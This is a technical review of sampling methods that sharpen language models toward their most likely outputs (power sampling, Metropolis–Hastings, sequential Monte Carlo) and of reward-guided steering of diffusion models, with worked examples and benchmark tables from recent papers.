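Low-temperature decoding also sharpens a model. It raises each next-token probability to the power α and normalises at every step. (The decoding temperature is 1/α, which is not the β of the target.) The power distribution normalises only once, over complete texts. With α = 2, the two-token example gives:

| Output | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
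|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| AY | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| BX | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| BY | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| First token is A | 0.60 | 0.787 | 0.692 |

The power distribution favours A more strongly because one likely text follows it, while B's probability is split between two. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the exact next-token rule as

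σ(c | u) ∝ p0(c | u)^α · ζ(uc), where ζ(u) = Σ p0(rest | u)^α

and the sum runs over all ways to finish the text u. Low-temperature decoding leaves out the lookahead factor ζ. In the example, ζ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after A and 0.5 after B, so the two openings have weights 0.36 × 0.82 and 0.16 × 0.5. The value function of the earlier sections is p0(u)^(α−1)·ζ(u) here, and estimating it is again the hard part.

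Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that either plans its answer to a sum (probability 0.4) or guesses (0.6). Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At α = 4, the model plans only 16% of the time under low-temperature decoding, because guessing is the more likely first step. It plans 55% of the time under the power distribution, because the correct planned solution is the most likely complete text. Right answers make up 71% of the base model's outputs, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

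The example works because the planned solution has only one wording. If the model could word it in four equally likely ways, each wording would have a probability of 0.095 instead of 0.38, and less than 2% of samples from the power distribution would be planned solutions.

### The case for sharpening

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has greatly improved language models' reasoning. Karan and Du start from a claim in earlier work that this training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already produces. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Trained models do better at k = 1, but base models overtake them at large k, which suggests that training made some of the base model's solutions more frequent and lost others.

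Karan and Du found that, on mathematics problems, a model trained with GRPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training, produced answers concentrated where the base model's likelihood is highest. If training has mainly this effect, a sampler could target those regions directly. This works only if a text's probability under the base model is a good indicator of whether it is correct. A checker-based target doesn't depend on this condition, and it also preserves the relative odds of different correct solutions, whereas the power distribution changes them.

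### Metropolis–Hastings

Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953. It works for any target whose density is known up to the constant Z. The algorithm keeps one current output x and revises it repeatedly, rather than drawing independent outputs.

1. Draw a candidate x′ from a proposal q(x′ | x), which may depend on x.
2. Compute the acceptance probability

   min(1, σ(x′)·q(x | x′) / (σ(x)·q(x′ | x)))

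3. Move to x′ with that probability. Otherwise keep x for another round.

The rule uses only a ratio of target densities, so Z cancels. To see why the rule works, suppose the current output already follows the target and the acceptance ratio for a move from x to x′ is below 1. The probability of being at x and moving to x′ is then σ(x)·q(x′ | x) times that ratio, which equals σ(x′)·q(x | x′). This is also the probability of being at x′ and moving to x, since the sampler always accepts the reverse move. Moves between any two outputs are therefore equally likely in both directions, so the distribution doesn't change. From any other starting distribution, the process approaches the target if the proposals can eventually reach every output and the process doesn't return to the same output at fixed intervals.

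If every proposal in the two-token example with α = 2 is a fresh draw from the base model, the acceptance ratio simplifies to p0(x′)/p0(x). A sampler at BX always accepts a move to AX, while one at AX accepts a move to BX with probability 0.20/0.54 = 0.37. The probability of AX rises from 0.54 at the start to 0.70 after one round and 0.76 after two, and converges to 0.777.

The number of rounds needed to get close to the target, called the mixing time, can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Drawing a whole new solution would also discard the good parts of the current one.

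### Revising a solution block by block

Karan and Du's proposal therefore chooses a cut position uniformly at random, keeps the text before it and resamples the rest from the base model at temperature 1/α. To avoid starting from a poor complete text, the sampler builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it runs ten rounds of Metropolis–Hastings on everything written so far, with the power distribution over texts of that length as the target. Cuts can fall in any earlier block.

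With this proposal, the token probabilities cancel from the acceptance ratio, leaving the product of the normalisers Σ p0(v | u)^α over the rewritten positions, divided by the same product for the old version. Here v runs over the vocabulary. A normaliser is near 1 when the model is almost certain of the next token and small when many tokens are plausible. The sampler therefore tends to accept a revision if the model was more certain of the next token at each step than in the old version.

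They tested the method at α = 4 on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The GRPO models had been trained on other problems from the MATH collection. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one answer per question.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
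|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
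| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beats the base model in all nine rows, but low-temperature decoding, which needs no extra computation, provides most of the gain in eight of them. On mathematics, GRPO scores 3 to 4 points higher than power sampling for the two Qwen models. Power sampling's largest win over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is mostly due to GRPO training having made that model worse at programming. Some differences could also be due to chance, because the test sets are small: a single accuracy figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points on HumanEval and GPQA.

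For all three models, an automated judge scored power sampling slightly higher than GRPO on general requests, which have no checkable answer. On MATH500, power sampling's pass@k was well above GRPO's for k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for an average solution of 679 tokens. Their formula leaves out lower-order terms, and a fuller count gives about 12 times as many. The rounds must also run one after another, which further increases the waiting time.

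### Faster samplers and better exploration

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated revisions by estimating ζ, which is the average of p0(rest | u)^(α−1) over continuations of u sampled from the base model. They use eight continuations for each of eight candidates. Dividing these noisy estimates by their sum introduces a bias, which they reduce by recomputing the result with each continuation left out in turn. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method took 0.22 minutes per prompt and was 75.8% accurate, compared with 2.5 minutes and 74.8% for Metropolis–Hastings. Majority voting over 16 ordinary samples was 78.9% accurate.

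In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use sequential Monte Carlo with 64 particles. They weight each unfinished text by p0(u)^(α−1), which omits ζ, and rely on resampling to favour the texts that turn out well. They prove that temperature 1/α is the best proposal that doesn't look ahead, because the incremental weight is then the same whichever token the program draws. This weight is again the normaliser Σ p0(v | u)^α, so particles lose weight wherever the model is uncertain. Raising α gradually over the first 100 tokens keeps the early weights from diverging too quickly, and it improved accuracy by 2.2 points.

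On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding and Metropolis–Hastings took 28.3 times as long, a reported speed-up of 17.6 times. Their accuracy was about the same (71.5% and 70.6%). Power-SMC processes 64 tokens for every token it returns, more than Metropolis–Hastings does at this length, but it takes less time because a graphics processor can handle them in one batch.

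A cut chosen uniformly at random also usually lands in the middle of a calculation, so the revision changes details but keeps the overall approach. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (the same title as Karan and Du's paper), cut more often where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, which they take as a sign of a decision. To test this, they rewrote solutions 16 times from positions with large and small jumps. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones. The acceptance rule corrects for the uneven choice of cuts, so the target distribution stays the same.

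They also prove that the mixing time can grow with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. The proof assumes a nearly symmetric tree of possible solutions in which entropy jumps occur exactly at the branches. In their experiments, the change raised accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, their own version of Power-SMC reached 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

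*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs several chains at once with different values of α. Chains with a small α move freely between approaches, while chains with a large α refine their current text. Neighbouring chains regularly propose to swap texts. If the text from the chain with the smaller α is more probable under the base model, the swap is always accepted. If it is less probable by one nat and the values of α are 2 and 4, the swap is accepted with probability exp(−2), or about 0.14. Swaps use stored probabilities, so they need no further network evaluations.

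They also found an error in earlier implementations. Each revision stopped at the current text's length, so a solution could get shorter but never longer, and the sampler could not converge to its target. Their version always allows revisions up to a fixed maximum length.

With Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, parallel chains scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 83.9% for ordinary decoding and 86.4% for GRPO. A single chain with the same number of tokens scored 85.6%, and parallel chains without swaps scored 86.0%. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, parallel chains beat the single chain by 3 points, or about two problems. Earlier samplers did poorly on this model. Power sampling with one chain scored 82.2% on MATH500, below ordinary decoding, and Power-SMC lost 7.7 points on AIME.

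### Do the samplers reach the target?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that, at realistic budgets, each of the first three samplers just keeps the most likely candidates it finds instead of drawing from the power distribution.

The evidence is clearest for Power-SMC. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final texts all grew from only six beginnings. On one MATH500 question, the likelihoods of its samples hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although samples from the target should become more likely as α rises. For the rollout method, the argument is that p0(rest | u)^(α−1) varies so much between long continuations that the largest of the eight terms determines the average.

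The case against Metropolis–Hastings is weaker. Talwar and colleagues show that its chains stagnate as α grows and accept proposals mainly based on likelihood. But a correct sampler would also move less often when the target is sharper. And with proposals at temperature 1/α, which Karan and Du used for reasoning, the token probabilities cancel, so acceptance depends on the normalisers. Over hundreds of tokens, these may still differ enough to make acceptance nearly deterministic.

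If finding likely texts is all that matters, a method that isn't designed to sample from the target should do as well as one that is. Talwar and colleagues tested one such method, which runs 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. The following table compares this with other results for the same model and test.

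| Method | Karan and Du | Ji and colleagues | Azizi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 35.9 | 39.0 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 62.8 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Most likely of N complete texts | – | 65.0 (N = 32) | 67.0 (N = 64) | – | 67.2 (N = 16) |
| Selection with resampling | – | – | – | – | 70.0 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 67.4 | – |
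| Rollout estimates | – | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.4 | – |
| Power-SMC | – | – | 71.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Cuts at entropy jumps | – | – | – | 71.9 | – |

The repeated figures in the first three columns are probably not independent reruns. The base model scores 11 to 14 points lower in the other two columns than in the first three, while all the power samplers score between 67.4% and 71.9%. Differences in set-up are therefore larger than any difference between samplers.

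The table also explains an apparent conflict over whether selection can match these samplers. Azizi and colleagues' sampler beat best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own sampler, which still won in all six settings with ordinary samples and in five of six with low-temperature ones. These results are good evidence that choosing among finished texts is not enough, but neither study's comparison included selection during generation. In Talwar and colleagues' study, that method came within a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for all three models but scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below it on GPQA, so the match is limited to mathematics.

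### When the target itself is the problem

Talwar and colleagues also tried to sample from the power distribution more faithfully. Their method, Power-RLOO, fine-tunes the model by policy gradient to minimise the reverse KL to that distribution. The model always samples at temperature 1/α, so it only has to learn the lookahead factor that temperature sampling lacks. At α = 4, Power-RLOO gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 76.9% and 35.8% for Power-SMC. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 (43.6% against 46.6%). For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the outputs collapsed to very short texts, and no score is available.

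This collapse follows from the target. Suppose a base model returns an empty answer once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise writes one of e¹⁰⁰ equally likely solutions, a plausible variety for several hundred tokens. At α = 4, the empty answer has an unnormalised weight of 10⁻¹⁶, while all the solutions together have a weight of about e¹⁰⁰ · e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰. An exact sampler would almost always return the empty answer. Karan and Du's solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, which is consistent with their sampler staying far from its target. An instruction-tuned model gives very short answers so little probability that the problem may not arise.

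Talwar and colleagues tested only three models on two benchmarks with one random seed, and they capped solutions at 1,564 tokens, about half of Karan and Du's limit. Their accuracy comparison has no Metropolis–Hastings results. Power-RLOO is an approximation, and reverse KL can drop parts of the target. They also write that picking the text with the highest average log probability beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their table shows the opposite for the two models that have results.

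Sharpening can also make a majority vote over several samples less accurate, even when it makes each sample more likely to be right. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports that sharpening at α = 4 lowered the accuracy of majority voting over eight samples in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose two solutions with probability 0.2 each lead to the right answer, one solution with probability 0.25 leads to a particular wrong answer, and 35 other wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. The right answer wins a large vote because its total probability is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the leading wrong answer. Sharpening at α = 4 raises the right answer's probability to 0.45 but raises the leading wrong answer's to 0.55, so the wrong answer wins.

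Pass@k doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the total probability of right answers. In the example, pass@8 rises from 98.3% to 99.2%. The high pass@k of power samplers therefore shows that they still produce right answers within k samples, but not that their samples are as varied as the base model's. Ji and colleagues measured variety more directly, by counting repeated answers among eight samples. The repetition rate was 62.5% for their sampler, 58.3% for low-temperature decoding and 83.3% for GRPO.

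Yang and colleagues add that the same α affects some prompts much more than others. For α close to 1, the sharpened model's KL divergence from the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p0(x), which differs widely between prompts. They propose weighting samples by their likelihood rank within each prompt, with a gain that levels off near the top of the ranking, and report that this beats ordinary voting over the same samples.

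### What remains of the sharpening claim

The best-supported finding is that sampling from a sharpened distribution can improve a frozen model's single answers without a checker. Several groups have obtained this result with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The gain over low-temperature decoding is usually a few points on mathematics and is less consistent on other tasks. With Qwen3-8B, a clear improvement on MATH500 required parallel chains.

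There is much weaker evidence that the gain comes from sampling the power distribution. The samplers probably don't reach that distribution, a cruder selection rule does nearly as well on mathematics, and for one base model the target appears to put most of its probability on very short texts. The results with entropy jumps and swaps show that better exploration helps, but it would also help a search for likely solutions.

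Equal test scores cannot establish whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model. One result from Ji and colleagues is consistent with that claim. Their sampler raised DeepSeek-Math-7B from 36.2% to 46.4% on MATH500, but raised the version already trained with GRPO only from 49.2% to 50.2%, perhaps because training had already achieved most of the available gain. However, any training that makes a model more confident in its answers might reduce the sampler's benefit in the same way. The GRPO models in Karan and Du's comparison were also trained only on mathematics problems from one collection, so their scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with broader data or far more computation.

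## Steering diffusion models during denoising

Exact steering adds the gradient of log V(xₜ, t) to the score, where V is the average weight of the clean images that xₜ could denoise to. The base model doesn't supply V. Reward models and classifiers evaluate only finished images, and estimating V by averaging over many completions of xₜ takes a full denoising run for each. The review *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steering methods as different approximations to the same ideal step, which reweights the base model's possible next images by their value V.

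### Scoring the predicted clean image

Most methods take a shortcut. The score is enough to compute the average of all the clean images that fit xₜ, using Tweedie's formula:

x̂(xₜ) = (xₜ + bₜ²·∇ log pₜ(xₜ)) / aₜ

The program gives x̂ to the scorer and uses φ(x̂) in place of V. The widely used method diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) then adds the gradient of log φ(x̂) to the diffusion model's score.

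*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) describes two approximations in this shortcut. It uses an average reward where the target requires an average of exponentiated rewards, and it scores the average image, x̂, instead of averaging the scores of the possible images. In heavy noise, x̂ is a blur. If a dog could be on the left or on the right, x̂ shows a faint dog on both sides, and the scorer wasn't trained on such pictures. In a two-dimensional test, Jain and colleagues found x̂ fairly accurate near the end of denoising and essentially random near the start.

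The shortcut can be badly wrong even when x̂ is exact. Suppose the base model produces standard normal numbers, aₜ² + bₜ² = 1, and the weight exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²)) favours numbers near m. Let ᾱ = aₜ² be the fraction of the variance of xₜ that comes from the signal. Given xₜ, the clean number has mean √ᾱ·xₜ and variance 1 − ᾱ. Averaging the weight over this distribution gives the exact gradient, while the shortcut evaluates the weight only at the mean:

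exact: ∇ log V = √ᾱ·(m − √ᾱ·xₜ) / (s² + 1 − ᾱ)

shortcut: ∇ log φ(x̂) = √ᾱ·(m − √ᾱ·xₜ) / s²

The shortcut's denominator omits 1 − ᾱ, the remaining uncertainty about the clean number. With s² = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.1, the denominator is 0.1 instead of 1.0, so the gradient is ten times too strong.

| Signal fraction ᾱ | Exact denominator | Shortcut's denominator | Shortcut's gradient ÷ exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
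| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The gradient is nearly right by the end, but the finished samples still have the wrong distribution. With a stochastic sampler and very small steps, the shortcut produces samples with mean m and variance 0.05, while the target has mean 0.91m and variance 0.091, so the samples are too close to m and to each other. For the weight exp(x) from the earlier example, the shortcut is exact because the log weight is linear and the uncertainty is the same for every xₜ.

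### Cheaper gradients and weaker guidance

DPS also takes a lot of memory, because the program has to differentiate through the denoising network as well as the scorer. If v is the gradient of log φ at x̂, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log pₜ, the chain rule gives

∇ log φ(x̂(xₜ)) = (v + bₜ²·H·v) / aₜ

LAGS, Kim and colleagues' method for weighted sampling from frozen models, estimates H·v without forming H. It evaluates the score again at xₜ + ηv, for a small η, and divides the change in the score by η. This requires one more network evaluation instead of differentiating through the network.

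LAGS also weakens the guidance in heavy noise, where the bound on its error is largest. It multiplies the gradient by

ᾱ² / (ᾱ² + c·(1 − ᾱ)²)

where c is a constant to tune. In the Gaussian example, the correct multiplier is s²/(s² + 1 − ᾱ), and no single c reproduces it. Setting c = 1/9 gives the correct 0.1 at ᾱ = 0.1, but 0.9 instead of 0.17 at ᾱ = 0.5. The derivation of the schedule assumes that the shortcut's error is uncorrelated with the correct guidance, while in this example the error is a fixed multiple of it at each noise level. Without that assumption, the analysis yields a switch that turns guidance fully on or off. Kim and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.2 to 4.7 times over earlier methods, with equal or better results, in tests that extend to the large image model Stable Diffusion XL.

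### Correcting the shortcut with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo works for diffusion as it does for text, with noisy images as particles. When a particle moves from xₜ to a less noisy x_new, the program multiplies its weight by

p0(x_new | xₜ)/q(x_new | xₜ) · V̂(x_new)/V̂(xₜ)

where q is the proposal and V̂ is the estimated value. Resampling works as before, and the true weight φ again replaces V̂ at the last step, so the samples approach the target as K grows, even if V̂ is biased. Three well-known methods differ in their choices of q and V̂.

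| Method | Proposal q | Estimated value V̂ | Needs gradients of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman–Kac (FK) steering | Base model's step | φ(x̂) | No |
| Twisted diffusion sampler (TDS) | Base step shifted along ∇ log φ(x̂) | φ(x̂) | Yes |
| Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) | As in TDS, with the shift scaled by λ | φ(x̂)^λ, with λ rising to 1 | Yes |

When the base model is the proposal, the density ratio is 1, so for a reward r, FK steering multiplies a particle's weight by exp((r(x̂_new) − r(x̂ₜ))/β). The particle gains weight when the reward of its predicted clean image rises. The method needs only reward values, not gradients, so it also works when the reward comes from a physics simulation. Uehara and colleagues point out that many rewards in molecular design can't be differentiated.

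TDS uses the gradient to move particles in a promising direction before weighting them. The base step and the shifted step are Gaussians with the same variance, so their density ratio is easy to compute. The ratio lowers the weight of a particle that the gradient has pushed too far from where the base model would have moved it.

The correction is reliable only with enough particles. In the Gaussian example with m = 2, suppose 1,000 particles follow the base model and the program first resamples at ᾱ = 0.1. Their effective sample size is about 735 with exact values but about 1 with the shortcut, in which case nearly all the survivors are copies of a few particles. Fresh noise makes the copies differ again, but they can diverge less as the remaining noise shrinks.

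DAS addresses this by introducing the reward gradually, with an exponent λ that is small when the noise is heavy and reaches 1 for the finished image. In the example, λ = 0.1 at ᾱ = 0.1 would make the estimated value proportional to the exact one and restore the effective sample size of 735. For real images, nobody knows the exact value, so the schedule for λ is a guess.

### Choosing among candidates at each step

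A simpler approach keeps the particles separate. At each step, the program draws several candidates for the next noisy image from the base model and keeps one with probability proportional to its estimated value. With exact values and many candidates, this approximates the ideal step. Uehara and colleagues call it value-based importance sampling, or beam search when the program keeps the highest-valued candidates instead. They show that rewards rise with the number of candidates in protein design and image aesthetics.

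Keeping the chains separate prevents them from collapsing onto a single ancestor, but it also means that a chain that started badly can't be replaced by a copy of a better one. No importance weight corrects for errors in the values. As with text, always keeping the best candidate doesn't produce samples from the target density.

### Passing final scores back to earlier steps

Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS) avoids the shortcut by learning values from finished images. It stores denoising runs as a tree whose nodes are noisy images, and each round has four stages.

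1. Selection: starting from the root, choose among the stored children of each node with probability proportional to their estimated values.
2. Expansion: on reaching a node that may have more children, draw a new one from the base model.
3. Rollout: denoise the new child to a finished image and store the whole path.
4. Backup: score the image, then set each earlier node's value to the average of its children's values.

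Suppose a noisy image has two children. The images finished from the first child have weights 1 and 1, and those from the second have weights 1 and 4. The children's values are the averages of these weights, 1 and 2.5, and their parent's value is 1.75. The next round chooses the second child with probability 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. The program allows a node more children as it visits the node more often, so promising regions receive more of the computation.

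Jain and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the target as the number of rounds grows, if the reward is bounded. In a two-dimensional test, they compared the value estimates with averages over 1,000 rollouts. The shortcut and a single rollout both had high bias and variance, especially at high noise levels, and the tree reduced bias and variance.

They then compared the methods on images, using one million evaluations of the diffusion model for each method. They used a classifier to steer unconditional models of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The first three columns of numbers give the Fréchet inception distance, which compares features of generated and real images (lower is better).

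| Method | Single digits | Even or odd digits | CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-10: average log probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.359 | 0.123 | 0.486 | −0.002 |
| FK steering | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.313 | −0.102 |
| TDS | 0.087 | 0.053 | 0.487 | −0.046 |
| DAS | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.241 | −0.584 |
| DTS | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.195 | −0.305 |

DTS produces the samples closest to the real images in all three tasks. On CIFAR-10, the three methods with the highest classifier scores produce the samples furthest from the real images. The classifier is only about 85% accurate and should give some real images lower scores, so near-perfect scores for every sample suggest that a method has pushed its samples too far towards high scores. TDS and FK steering concentrated on a few kinds of image, and TDS produced too many twos and too few fours when the target was even digits. Distance from the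 real images is only a proxy for distance from the target, because an imperfect classifier defines a target that differs from the real images of a class.

The comparison also favours the tree method because drawing another image takes no model evaluations once the tree exists, and the test used 5,000 images per class. The advantage is smaller when only one image per prompt is needed, and drawing far more images than the tree has leaves produces repeats. For single images, Jain and colleagues use a search version that follows the highest-value branches, with a bonus for rarely visited ones. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it matched best-of-N's rewards with up to five times fewer evaluations. FK steering reached higher aesthetic scores than the tree search, but its images were visibly over-optimised for the score.

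### Random steps from a deterministic sampler

Particle and search methods need randomness during denoising, because copies of one noisy image would otherwise all become the same picture. Large image models usually run with deterministic samplers, which give better images for the same number of model evaluations. Switching to a stochastic sampler can therefore lower image quality by more than resampling raises it.

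*GLASS Flows*, by Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025), removes this conflict by sampling each random transition with a deterministic method. To move from xₜ to a less noisy image, the program draws fresh noise, which is the only source of randomness, and transforms it along an ordinary differential equation that depends on xₜ.

This inner equation requires the average clean image given two noisy views, xₜ and the state the program is currently transforming. The original network accepts only one noisy image, but a suitable weighted average of the two views contains all their information about the clean image. For example, averaging two independent views with noise variance 1 gives one view with noise variance 1/2. The network can denoise that average at the matching noise level, so it needs no retraining. The correlation ρ between the noise before and after a transition sets how much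 the image changes.

Holderrieth and colleagues tested the method on the text-to-image model FLUX. Every method in the table used eight particles or images and 400 network evaluations per prompt. The first four columns give scores on the reward being optimised. The last column gives results on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, for the runs that optimised ImageReward.

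| Method | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, stochastic sampler | 36.9 | 23.1 | 0.303 | 1.16 | 65.3 |
| Best-of-8, deterministic sampler | 38.5 | 23.8 | 0.315 | 1.31 | 71.8 |
| FK steering, stochastic sampler | 39.0 | 23.4 | 0.295 | 1.19 | 63.8 |
| Best-of-8, GLASS with ρ = 0.4 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 0.316 | 1.32 | 71.9 |
| FK steering, GLASS with ρ = 0.4 | 39.8 | 24.1 | 0.318 | 1.40 | 74.3 |

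Ordinary FK steering beats deterministic best-of-8 on only one of the four rewards. FK steering with GLASS beats it on all four, but resampling accounts for a modest share of the improvement. On ImageReward, replacing the stochastic sampler with a deterministic one adds 0.15 to best-of-8, while resampling adds 0.08 to best-of-8 with GLASS.

Performance also depends on ρ. With ρ set to the standard stochastic sampler's correlation, FK steering with GLASS reached 1.37 on ImageReward but only 68.2 on GenEval, below deterministic best-of-8. Holderrieth and colleagues chose ρ = 0.4 because it worked best for FLUX, and caution that other models may need a different value. Adding reward gradients at a lower resolution raised ImageReward from 1.45 to 1.52 and GenEval from 72.7 to 73.1.

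### Cheaper values from existing reward models

When an image model works on compressed images, the shortcut requires running the denoiser, a decoder and a reward model for each particle. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) replaces this chain with one network that scores noisy images directly. Its first layers come from the diffusion model, which already handles noise, and its last layers come from a pretrained reward model. A small layer translates between them.

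The method tries many pairs of layers to find where to join the diffusion model to the reward model. For each pair, it computes the linear map that best turns the diffusion model's features of a noisy image into the reward model's features of the clean one. It keeps the pair with the smallest error and trains the joined network to predict the clean image's reward. Adapting a CLIP model to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 10 GPU-hours.

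The stitched network avoids scoring a blurred image, but it learns the average reward rather than the logarithm of the average weight. In the Gaussian example, a perfectly trained stitched network would have the same gradient as the shortcut, which is ten times too strong at ᾱ = 0.1. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* justifies the choice by more stable training and notes that the two quantities agree to leading order when rewards are small.

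With HPSv2, a model of human preferences, as the reward, guidance by the stitched network took 16.5 seconds per image and 26.0 gigabytes of peak memory, compared with 52.8 seconds and 56.4 gigabytes for DPS. It also achieved a higher HPSv2 score, 0.348 compared with 0.335.

The experiments confirm the weakness of ordinary FK steering. In six combinations of image model and reward with four particles, it scored lower than best-of-N four times and the same twice on the score it was optimising. With the stitched network, each particle could draw several candidates for its next step and keep the best, and this version scored higher than best-of-N in all six. Its gain in HPSv2 over best-of-N was 0.019 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but only 0.004 for FLUX.

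These tests measure computation in time instead of model evaluations. On FLUX, eight particles with six candidates each matched ordinary FK steering with 14 particles in 33% less time. Since the program keeps the best candidate without correcting for that choice, the higher scores don't show that the samples are closer to the target.

### Rejecting single steps

Rejection sampling can also be applied to one denoising step at a time. The sampler draws the next noisy image from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to its estimated value. If it rejects the draw, it repeats only that step. This samples exactly from the distribution that the estimated values define for each step, but dividing by a single upper bound on all values makes most acceptance probabilities very small.

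*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bound depend on the current state. In the two-token example with exact values, the sampler draws an average of five tokens per finished output if the bound is 4 at both steps. If the bound is 2.5 for the first token, 1 after A and 4 after B, it draws an average of 2.9, and the output still follows the target exactly.

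For a diffusion model, the exact bounds are unknown. Madhow and colleagues train a baseline to predict them, then add a margin so that the next value exceeds the sum with probability at most δ. They compute the margin with a Chernoff bound on rare large values. When the next value does exceed the sum, the sampler accepts with probability 1, which makes the outputs with the highest values slightly too rare. A smaller δ reduces this error but causes more rejections.

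A test of the method used a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians in which the rewarded region had a probability of about 0.001 under the base model. The method used 5.5 times the computation of ordinary sampling, while exact rejection at each step used 69 times as much. The samples closely matched those of exact rejection. Both differed from the true target because the value estimates were imperfect, and rejecting steps can't correct those errors. Generating three samples with the method and keeping the best brought the result closer to the target.

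### Better proposals

As with text, proposals from the base model waste computation when good outputs are rare. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* therefore learns a value function that changes the proposals. But the first proposals are far from the target, so a few paths with very large weights would dominate the training data.

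The method approaches the target in stages. In each round it generates paths with the current proposal and raises their importance weights to a power between 0 and 1. It chooses the power so that the reweighted distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current proposal. It then fits the value function to the reweighted paths and starts the next round from the improved proposal. In the earlier example of 100 coin flips, raising the weights to the power 0.1 would reduce the number of draws per effective sample from 2.8 million to 1.2.

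In tests on text-to-image generation and diffusion models of text, the new method improved the main objective in both at the same inference budget, with a trade-off between quality and diversity. Learning the value function takes additional computation and must be repeated for each new reward.

Best-of-N Guidance changes the proposals without any training. It builds on another way of writing the exact correction:

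∇ log V(xₜ, t) = (aₜ/bₜ²) · (average clean image under the target − x̂(xₜ))

Both averages are over the clean images that could have produced xₜ when noise was added. The average under the target is unknown, so *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the predicted clean image that scores highest among all the particles. Every other particle moves towards that image, while the best one follows the base model. This needs no reward gradients or extra evaluations of the diffusion network.

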